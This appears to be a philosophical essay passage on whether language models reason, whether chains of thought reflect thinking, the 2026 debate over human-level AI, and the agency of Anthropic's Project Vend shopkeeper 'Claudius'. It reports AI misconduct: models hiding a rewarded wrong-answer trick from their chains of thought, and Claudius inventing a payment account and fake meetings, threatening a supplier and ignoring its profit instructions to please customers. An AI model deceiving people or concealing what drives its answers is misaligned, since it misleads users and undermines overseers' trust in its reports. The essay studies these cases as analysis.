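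Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance explains why. Competence is the underlying ability, such as a speaker's knowledge of grammar, and performance is what someone does on a given occasion. A tired speaker can get lost in a long sentence and still know the grammar. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have applied the distinction to language models. For example, models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues think this failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

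The Tower of Hanoi test requires a model to know a method and carry it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake. Failing a puzzle that takes 255 moves is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the method. Someone who knows how to do long multiplication may still get the product of two 20-digit numbers wrong.

A defender of the model could explain away any failure by saying that the model had the competence but something got in the way, so the defender should say what the obstacle was, and somebody should then remove it and see whether the model succeeds. Lawsen's explanation about output limits failed this test at eight disks, because Gemini still failed when it had to write only a few moves at a time. The explanation that errors accumulate did better, since voting and shorter tasks led to success.

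Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people on their puzzles. Few people could write out all 255 moves for eight disks correctly with no disks to look at, and those who failed would still have been thinking. People's results also depend on how the puzzle is presented. In 1985, Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people versions of the Tower of Hanoi with different stories but the same underlying structure. Some versions took 16 times as long to solve as others. As with Wason's card puzzle, people can use an ability well in one setting and badly in another.

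Failures can still count as evidence against a capacity when a rival explanation fits their pattern better. Grzankowski and colleagues describe an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "That boy is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the story said that the *mother* had died in the crash. A model that recalled the familiar answer would make this mistake almost every time, while one that followed the story would be unlikely to make it.

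Such a failure is good evidence that the model didn't reason its way to that answer, but weaker evidence that it never reasons, because people make similar mistakes. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though the ark was Noah's.

In Apple's tests, Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it often went wrong by the fourth crossing of a short river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has fewer examples of larger river puzzles, which would suggest that Claude relied on recall. Lawsen offers another explanation, that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a river puzzle can require searching among several options.

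Researchers could test these explanations by starting the disks in an unusual arrangement that takes only ten moves to solve. If a model that can solve the standard tower fails at this one, recall better explains its success. If it solves short puzzles from any arrangement and fails only when the solution is long, the better explanation is that it can solve the puzzle but makes slips.

### Whether the chain of thought is thinking

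Apple's researchers studied the models' chains of thought as well as their answers. On easy puzzles, Claude often wrote down a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. On hard puzzles, it often settled on a wrong solution early and never found a correct one. Readers may naturally take these chains of thought as a record of the model's thinking.

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues warned against this in 2025 in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They argue that the text a model writes before its answer may improve the answer without meaning what it seems to mean, and that reading it as thought makes people trust the answer too much. Part of their evidence comes from small networks that their group trained to find routes through mazes. Some networks learned from step-by-step records of a correct search, and others from records paired with the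 wrong mazes. The networks trained on mismatched records solved about as many mazes, and sometimes more, although the steps they had learned to write had nothing to do with the maze they were solving.

This shows that intermediate text can help for reasons unrelated to its apparent meaning. But these were small networks that learned a single task from scratch. A large model that writes "disk 3 is now on the middle peg" may well use that information to choose its next move. Researchers can test this by changing the text. In 2023, a team at Anthropic inserted mistakes into models' chains of thought and found that the final answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever changed on others.

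A chain of thought can also leave out what determined the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also trained a model in six settings that rewarded choosing a particular wrong answer. The model learned to choose that answer nearly every time, but in five of the six settings its chain of thought mentioned the trick in fewer than 2% of cases.

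These hints were easy to use without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later tried hints so complicated that a model could hardly use them without working through them in writing. The model's chain of thought then almost always showed that it was using the hint. So a chain of thought is probably more informative about a long calculation than about a simple influence such as a professor's opinion.

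People also leave out what influenced them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right got 40% of the votes and the pair on the far left 12%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

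Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a 1931 experiment that closely resembles Anthropic's. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. When they got stuck, he brushed against one cord as if by accident and set it swinging. Many soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

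Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. Other psychologists think they went too far. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that what people say while they solve a problem is much more reliable than the explanations they give afterwards. A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud, because the model writes it before the answer. But it may not be as reliable, since models learn to write it from human examples and from rewards for correct answers.

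The shoppers had still made a choice, and Maier's participants had solved the problem. A wrong or incomplete account of how a person or model reached a conclusion doesn't show that they reached it without thinking. A convincing account doesn't show that a model did think, either, because the model might have recalled the answer and written plausible steps to go with it.

But a chain of thought can be more than an account of thinking. When someone works out 17 × 38 on paper, the figures she writes down help her reach the answer, and she would get a different answer if somebody secretly changed one. On the functional definition, a model's text can be part of its thinking in the same way, if it stands for something in the problem and the model uses it to reach its conclusion.

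Anna could apply this test to the line in which the chatbot noted that it had put the two cousins side by side. She would change the line to say that the aunt is too far from the door, then run the model again from that point. If the new plan moves the aunt and leaves the cousins where they were, what the chatbot writes affects how it repairs a plan. If the new plan separates the cousins anyway, the repair didn't depend on that line, though the network may have detected the mistake without writing it down.

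## The 2026 claim that AI has human-level intelligence

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They also argue that critics often hold machines to standards that hardly any person meets. For example, when a model fails a puzzle after 200 correct moves, most people would have failed there too.

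Chen and colleagues point out that "a human" could mean the top expert at each task, a composite person with every expert's skills, or an ordinary individual. A great physicist may know little number theory, so no real person matches the top experts at everything. Chen and colleagues conclude that a definition that excludes nearly all humans is not a definition of general intelligence.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, reject the individual as the standard, arguing that human intelligence is mainly social and collective. Comparing AI with people collectively may make sense if the question is whether AI will surpass humanity. But we also call individuals intelligent, and Chen and colleagues are asking whether a machine is intelligent in that sense.

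### Clear examples in place of a definition

Chen and colleagues use clear examples of what does and doesn't have general intelligence, instead of a strict definition or an exact threshold. Humans have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it calculates better than any human. From such cases they conclude that general intelligence means having enough breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (doing well in those fields), where the clear examples determine how much is enough.

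Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, according to Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the expert level. They don't require the superhuman level, because few people reach it.

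Reaching the levels is evidence of general intelligence but isn't required for it. Most people never win an olympiad medal, and we credit them with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have it, so no person can be a counterexample to their account. But this assumption leaves open what a machine must have in common with people besides good results.

### Bodies, understanding and goals

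Chen and colleagues reject the objection that intelligence needs a body. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis made him no less intelligent, though he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner replies in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that Hawking did have a body. He thinks people who stress the body usually mean that an intelligent being has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Daniel Story notes that some human cognitive tasks involve movement. The radio alien might therefore be intelligent but fail the informal definition that Chen and colleagues started from.

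Another objection is that language models don't understand anything because they have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. For example, a system might correctly say that a dropped glass would probably have survived if the floor had been carpeted. If correct answers are enough to meet this condition, it is too broad, because Block's table would give them too. A language model, however, can't work by looking up its answers in such a table.

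Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to set a task. But they deny that intelligence requires such autonomy. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately when asked and otherwise doing nothing. Conner finds this argument far too hasty, because a generally intelligent system may have to form new goals when its situation changes. OpenAI's charter also includes autonomy in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

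Human cases can't settle whether intelligence requires having goals of one's own, since even people who follow orders all day form some. But the imaginary oracle supports Chen and colleagues' view. If it could answer any question, including what a general should do when the enemy changes plans, it would be strange to call it unintelligent because it never volunteered the answer. OpenAI's definition suits the different purpose of identifying when machines could take over most paid work.

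Some critics object to how much energy, space and data the machines need to do well. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) suggests comparing people and machines that use the same energy and space. Otherwise, he says, we are firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. Others note that children learn from far fewer examples than models do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is right about chess skill, but people also call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and the answer will not persuade someone who uses the word that way.

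### Whether performance is the right evidence

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues confuse what intelligence is with how we detect it. He compares them to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that he has found gold. The miner may be right, but his definition can't establish that, because it doesn't distinguish gold from pyrite. Feser argues that a definition based on breadth and depth is also too broad, because an imitation of intelligence could have both. He adds that the informal definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just those that require intelligence.

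Starting from clear examples answers part of this, since chemists also had samples of gold before they knew what gold was. But the chemists then studied their samples, while Chen and colleagues judge new cases by performance alone. Feser proposes that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He says that skill in mathematics or science follows from these abilities, though immaturity or brain damage can block it. A commenter on his post points out that the same things can prevent someone from forming concepts or reasoning. So Feser, too, has to credit people with capacities they can't always use.

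Feser also claims that we already know computers aren't intelligent. However good a stage magician is, we know he isn't doing real magic, because his methods are ordinary. Similarly, Feser says, engineers design computers to imitate intelligence by methods that don't require any. But ordinary methods rule out magic because magic is supposed to be something they can't do. The dispute is about whether intelligence is like that too. Feser thinks it is for the same reason Searle gives, that a program responds to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meaning. The systems reply applies to this argument too.

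*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes an objection that doesn't depend on Searle. Engineers optimise language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, and Salvaggio argues that it is circular to then use that appearance to decide whether the models think. In his view, a model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law, and saying that it does know the law is a further inference.

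This is a good reason to discount signs that a system can produce without the ability they normally indicate, such as a warm, confident tone, which training on people's ratings directly rewards. The objection is weaker when producing the result is itself the ability. Salvaggio grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can, because code either runs or doesn't. Training for a test also doesn't invalidate it if passing requires the ability, as with a driving test. The expert level includes olympiad problems, which are more like a driving test than a confident tone, provided that the problems are new to the model.

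Vannacci (2026) objects in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes and compare them by their outputs. He argues that people built the models and we know how they work: training optimises them statistically to predict tokens. He says this explains their behaviour without intelligence, whereas we have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour. In his view, showing that a machine was intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain what it does.

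This argument has the same problems as the claim that a model only predicts the next token. Leon Bergen, one of the four (not the Bergen of the imitation-game experiments), says we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Even a complete account of the mechanism wouldn't rule out intelligence in a machine, any more than it would in a person.

Judging whether a chatbot is intelligent still differs from judging whether a person is, as the philosopher Tim Maudlin explains in a comment on Daily Nous. A glance is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store is fruit, but it wouldn't be if you learned that many people had been making convincing imitations. Similarly, when a person talks sensibly, we also know that she has a human brain and grew up among other people, which gives us more reason to infer that she is intelligent. We can't assume the same about a chatbot,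 so the same conversation is weaker evidence. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence when we have less background knowledge, although Chen and colleagues call it a bias to ask more of machines. This doesn't rule out that some amount of evidence could be enough, but Maudlin goes further and says that he would never accept output alone, because a lookup table could produce it.

### Ten abilities and one score

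Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims like this one confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. Marcus had already co-written a paper that sets a stricter standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, based on a theory psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

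| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models would presumably do better, but the zeros for long-term memory storage come from how developers deploy these models. The tests check whether a system remembers, for example, yesterday's conversation or the plot of a film it saw last weekend. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains that GPT-4 and GPT-5 score zero because their weights are frozen after training. Giving a model a long record of earlier work can hide the gap, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that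 fails over days or weeks.

A model with no long-term storage can't score above 90, so it can't be an AGI under this definition. GPT-5 loses 10 points for storage but 33 elsewhere, so even with full marks for storage it would score only 67.

Some critics think the penalty is too small. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent, and objects to weighting every ability equally. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a total of 90 could hide a kind of "amnesia", and recommend also reporting the separate scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also calculates geometric means, which multiply the scores together before taking a root, so that strength in one area can't make up for a zero in another. For working memory, GPT-5 scored zero on sounds, and has an ordinary average of 43.8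 out of 100 but a geometric mean of 1.9.

That may be a sensible way to judge a product, which is often only as useful as its weakest part, but it would be too narrow as a definition of general intelligence. A heavy enough penalty would give Henry Molaison a score near zero because of his amnesia, despite his above-average IQ.

### How a person would do

The published totals are only for models, but many people would clearly score below 100. Someone deaf from birth could lose up to 10 points for auditory processing and another 2 for remembering sounds. Even a healthy graduate would have trouble with the sample questions, which cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a calculus problem. Many educated people could answer one of these, but far fewer could answer all three.

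Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that a score of 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, not anyone with a degree, and that they aren't measuring machines against the combined knowledge of all educated people. But each skill can be common among educated adults even if very few adults have them all. So "a well-educated adult" is ambiguous in much the same way as "a human". If general intelligence required a score of 100, most people wouldn't have it. This isn't a fault if the score only measures engineers' progress towards a chosen target.

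Chen and colleagues treat people as the clear examples of general intelligence, so by their approach everyone in the last two paragraphs has it. If their levels of evidence were requirements, most people would meet the one for conversation but not the one for olympiad problems. S.A., whose aphasia left him with little grammar, might not meet the one for conversation either.

The opposite verdicts on AI come partly from different ways of comparing it with people. Chen and colleagues ask whether a machine can do enough to earn the credit we give individual people, while Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether it lacks any ability that a very capable person has. A system with uneven abilities can do extremely well by one standard and badly by the other, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI tends to be uneven, far above people at some things and far below them at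 others. The scoring used by Hendrycks and colleagues also contributes, because a model that knows more facts than anyone alive gets at most 10 points for that knowledge, and the excess can't offset weak visual processing.

The two groups also looked at different models, but much of their disagreement is verbal in Chalmers's sense, because they could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AI has human-level intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense but not in another. Calling a model intelligent doesn't settle factual questions about it, such as whether it can remember last week's conversation.

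### From intelligence to thinking

Chen and colleagues see today's models as the machines that Turing envisioned. But the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes on Daily Nous that Turing's paper is about thinking and hardly uses the word "intelligence" outside its title.

A system can think without being very intelligent, so GPT-4's total of 27 doesn't rule out that it thought. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the assumption that a machine either has a cognitive capacity at the human level or lacks it entirely. Such capacities come in degrees, in people as well as machines.

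Whether intelligence implies thinking depends on the definition of intelligence. Anything intelligent in Block's or Feser's sense thinks, because both build thought or reasoning into the definition, so one has to show that a machine reasons before calling it intelligent. If intelligence is only broad and strong performance, it is easier to establish but doesn't imply thinking, because Block's table would be intelligent in this sense without thinking.

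Real models can't work like that table, so when one solves many kinds of unfamiliar problems, some kind of reasoning is a plausible explanation. Its performance is then evidence of thinking, and the strength of that evidence depends on how plausible the other explanations are. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against inferring agency, experience or human-like understanding directly from broad performance.

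Ben could therefore accept everything Chen and colleagues claim about chatbots and still deny that the chatbot thought about the wedding, if he means conscious thought. Their evidence counts against him if thinking is defined functionally, though it doesn't show how the chatbot arrived at this particular plan.

A verdict on whether AI is intelligent is even weaker evidence of whether it has agency. Chen and colleagues deny that a system needs its own goals to be intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues assign 1 of the 100 points in their scoring to planning how to reach a given goal.

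## An AI agent running a shop: whose goals it pursues

Planning how to reach a goal counts for very little in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring of intelligence, but it is a large part of running a shop. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic set up the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. They told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The staff called the shopkeeper Claudius.

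### How an order went through the system

Claudius could search the web, write emails, change prices, exchange messages with customers on Slack (an office messaging service) and keep notes. Anthropic gives no full log of any decision, but its description of the tools shows roughly how an order would have worked. Suppose an employee asks for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk.

1. The software adds the employee's message to the model's input, which already contains the instructions about profit.
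2. The model's output is a request for a web search. The software runs the search and adds the results to the input. Claudius did find two suppliers of Dutch products this way.
3. To order the milk, the model writes an email to a wholesaler. Andon Labs secretly played the wholesalers, and the emails never left the experiment.
4. The model emails Andon Labs to have someone put the milk in the fridge, for an hourly fee, and sets a price at the checkout.
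5. The model saves a note of its new balance.

Claudius needed the notes because a month of messages would not fit into the model's input. By the time someone asks for more Chocomel, the first conversation may no longer be in the input, but the model can still look up the note. The model's weights don't change during this process. Anthropic says that Claudius "decided" what to stock, which is a natural way to describe these steps but doesn't settle whether Claudius had agency.

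### What it did well and badly

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances. When an employee suggested taking advance orders for special items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service that did so.

Claudius was bad at making money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. One employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they were 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount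 codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went better. The shop now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its manager.

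### Whether it wanted a profit

Claudius's losses don't show that it had no goals, since people also run shops that lose money. Its mistakes are better evidence of which goals it had than of whether it had any.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask when things could go well or badly for an AI system, starting with whether it could have beliefs and desires. They focus on "language agents", which combine a language model with files that record, in ordinary sentences, what the agent has observed, wants and plans. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. The software has the model rate each agent's memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what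 activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

Some philosophers hold that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Others hold that wanting something requires an internal representation of it that helps cause behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the party planner wants a party on either view. It acts as someone who wanted a party would, and the sentence about the party has a meaning and helps cause the invitations. Some philosophers suppose that minds store beliefs in an inner "language of thought", and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that for these agents that language is English.

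Claudius had similar files. A note of its balance could be a belief. Another note described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, so if that note was a belief, it was a false one. Claudius then used this story to explain itself to employees. The note could therefore be wrong and still guide behaviour, as theories of representation require.

Claudius's desires are harder to identify. The sentence about profit was in its instructions throughout, but Claudius often didn't act on it. Judging by its behaviour, it wanted to please whoever was writing to it at least as much as it wanted a profit. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful led it to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A man who keeps a "no sugar" note on his fridge but eats cake every night has a similar conflict, and he certainly has desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*,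 Goldstein and Levinstein look at dispositions to act as well as internal representations. That seems right, since a written goal that never affected behaviour would hardly be a desire.

Some theories would still exclude Claudius. On one theory, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. Another requires mental states to work as they do in scientific accounts of human psychology. Eric Schwitzgebel's view is in between. He counts a disposition to have certain experiences as part of belief, so on his view a system with the right behaviour and reasoning but no experiences would be a borderline believer.

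Patrick Butlin's account suggests how Claudius could have acquired a goal of pleasing people. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but those trained by supervised learning, in which they learn to match correct examples, are not. Both kinds learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning whether it makes something good possible later. A system that learned only from the immediate effect of each step would never buy stock, because buying it loses money at first. Claudius would have had to spend $15 on the Irn-Bru to bring in $100, a gain of $85 before delivery and labour.

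Developers train models like Claude partly by reward, so the model behind Claudius plausibly counts as an agent on Butlin's account. But nobody had rewarded it for running a shop profitably. Anthropic mentions rewarding sound business decisions only as a longer-term possibility. If reward gave the model goals, they probably had more to do with producing replies that people like and finishing tasks, which would fit the discounts it gave. This is a guess, because the model may instead have learned its eagerness to help from example conversations. On Butlin's view, learning from examples alone would not have made it an agent.

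### Agency in degrees

These accounts make it sound as if Claudius either was an agent or wasn't. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* instead describes a system's agency along five dimensions, each a matter of degree. Dung doesn't discuss the shop, but the table applies his dimensions to it.

| Dimension | What it involves | Claudius |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking the same result in many situations, and at a higher level choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | Found suppliers and restocked, but often gave up profit when customers asked |
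| Autonomy | Starting activity without a prompt, and at a higher level learning new behaviour and goals | Ran for weeks, but did not reliably learn from mistakes |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | Changed prices itself, but needed people to stock the fridge |
| Planning | Making decisions that build on one another to reach a goal | Set up advance orders, but priced metal cubes without research |
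| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons | Accepted an argument against discounts, then went back to them |

By these standards, Claudius had more agency than a chatbot that answers one question and stops. In the second phase, it could set itself reminders, and it sometimes exchanged messages overnight with Seymour Cash about "eternal transcendence". People had set up the channel and started the software, but nobody had prompted the individual messages.

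It is less clear that Claudius had more agency than a cat. Dung says that one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. Claudius could compare suppliers in another country, but a cat gains new preferences over its life and doesn't need anyone to carry things for it, so by this standard the two can't be ranked overall.

The efficacy dimension may partly measure how much power an agent has instead of how much agency. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome are agents but says their agency is diminished, because they can't affect the world without help. A company director may also get everything done through other people, yet we don't usually think of her as less of an agent for it. If efficacy partly measures power, Claudius's dependence on Andon Labs' staff is weak evidence against its agency. The discounts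 it gave are stronger evidence, because Claudius could have refused them without anyone's help.

An account of agency can also require much less than Dung's higher levels. Luciano Floridi argued in 2023 that AI is best understood as agency without intelligence. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) summarises the three features of an agent that he and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004: it affects its environment and responds to it, functions without direct outside control, and adapts as a result of past interactions. None of these requires beliefs, desires or even goals. Claudius meets the first two conditions and arguably the third, since it kept notes and responded to suggestions, though its weights never changed.

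On this account, Claudius's poor business sense doesn't matter, because an agent doesn't have to be intelligent. But a thermostat that reverses its rule when the heater starts cooling the room would plausibly count as an agent too. Floridi can accept that, since he wants a concept that covers many kinds of system. Someone who wants to know whether Claudius was trying to make a profit needs a more demanding concept.

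### Whether bankruptcy threatened it

Claudius doesn't meet the conditions for the minimal agency that Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde attribute to bacteria. One condition, as Fourie explains, is that an agent's norms must come from what it needs to exist.

Claudius could go bankrupt only because its instructions included a rule for bankruptcy. Anthropic could have let it run with a balance of minus $1,000, and the computer chips it ran on would have worked just as well. A bacterium that runs out of food dies whether or not anyone has written a rule about it. For similar reasons, Barandiaran and Lola Almendros deny that language models are agents. They say ChatGPT isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own norms and isn't the sustained source of its interactions, and they compare it to a library that talks. Claudius came somewhat closer to being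 a sustained source of its interactions, because it kept a business going for weeks.

Wissuchek and Zschech describe the condition about norms more loosely, as behaviour guided by specific goals, and hold that systems built on large models meet it. Claudius would probably meet it too. But their version leaves out the connection between a system's norms and its survival, which distinguished the bacterium from the shopkeeper.

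Suppose Andon Labs had paid for the computing out of the shop's earnings and switched Claudius off when the money ran out. Claudius would then have needed a profit to keep running. Barandiaran and his colleagues could reply that it still wouldn't make or repair its own parts, as a cell does. But it isn't obvious why a system has to do this for its order of chocolate milk to count as an action. The best answer is probably that nothing is good or bad for a system that doesn't maintain itself, so its only goals are the ones people have for it.

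### Playing the part of a shopkeeper

On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. After that it went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what triggered the episode.

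Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. In one of their examples, a chatbot plays twenty questions and is supposed to be thinking of an object. The model may not have settled on any object, and may only be playing the part of someone who has. If the user has it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Claudius may likewise have been playing the part of a human shopkeeper, who can sign contracts in person and wear a blazer.

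On this view, Claudius wanted a profit in roughly the way Macbeth wants the crown. The character has the desire, but we shouldn't assume the model does too. Shanahan and his colleagues don't think there is another agent with its own agenda behind the characters.

The comparison with Macbeth is limited because Claudius's customers paid real money and took home real cubes, whereas no king dies on stage. Shanahan and his colleagues recognise this, noting that if a chatbot tricks someone into sending money to a real account, the victim will find little comfort in knowing that it was only playing a role. Someone who plays a shopkeeper by buying stock, setting prices and serving customers for a month is running a shop. Playing the part well also requires some of a shopkeeper's abilities, just as an actor who has to solve an unscripted mystery on stage needs some of a detective's.

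So role play doesn't rule out agency in the functional sense, but it is a reason not to expect the character's goals to be stable. A human shopkeeper's beliefs about what kind of body she has don't normally change from one day to the next. Claudius's goals may have lasted only as long as the text in its input supported the role.

### Goals that come from people

Claudius's instructions were to make a profit, and its eagerness to please probably came from its training, so critics may conclude that none of its goals were its own. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that AI systems have no agency because people set their "intentions" from outside. In his view, they behave deterministically except where developers deliberately built in randomness.

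A cashier whose manager tells her to sell 100 sandwiches this week didn't choose that target, but she still acts when she sells them. Seymour Cash gave Claudius similar targets. Rehak could answer that the cashier has accepted the target for a reason of her own, such as her wages, and could resign. But she wants wages because she needs food and a home, and her hunger is a product of evolution. If she also takes pride in hard work, she may have learned that from her parents. If an agent had to choose all of its goals, nobody would be an agent, so that condition is too strict.

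A more plausible condition is that an agent can question its goals and give some of them up. Most adults can do this, but the toddler who fetches a stool to reach a biscuit probably can't, and she is clearly an agent. Claudius could discuss its aims, and it turned down some orders that might have made money, so profit wasn't its only standard. It got its other standards from training, much as people get many of theirs from upbringing.

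Engineers shape a model on purpose, whereas evolution had no purpose in giving people hunger. But parents can also shape a child on purpose. If a couple bring up their daughter to take over the family bakery and she comes to love baking, her wish to bake is hers, even though her parents planned it. Dung holds that an account of agency shouldn't depend on where a system's goals came from. But he admits that he assumes artificial agency is possible partly because a concept that excluded it couldn't be used to compare AI systems. The daughter's case is a reason to ignore origins even for someone who rejects that assumption.

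Determinism is also a poor reason to deny agency to machines but not to humans. If human brains turned out to be deterministic, most of us would still say that the cashier sold the sandwiches on purpose.

Rehak is more persuasive about control. When a system doesn't do what its operators want, they modify it. He also worries that calling it an agent distracts from the companies that build and use it. But a company can be responsible for what Claudius did even if Claudius had agency, since employers can be responsible for what their employees do.

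### Steps that nobody asked for

A chess program's builders give it the goal of winning. Dung notes that we can sometimes understand its moves during a game better by ascribing a further goal to it, such as capturing the queen. Nobody told the program to pursue this sub-goal, which arose because, given the state of the board, it needed to capture the queen to win.

Systems can therefore form goals that nobody gave them, but this doesn't make their ultimate goal their own. If a satnav directs you to a bridge because it's on the way to your aunt's house, getting to your aunt's house is still your goal.

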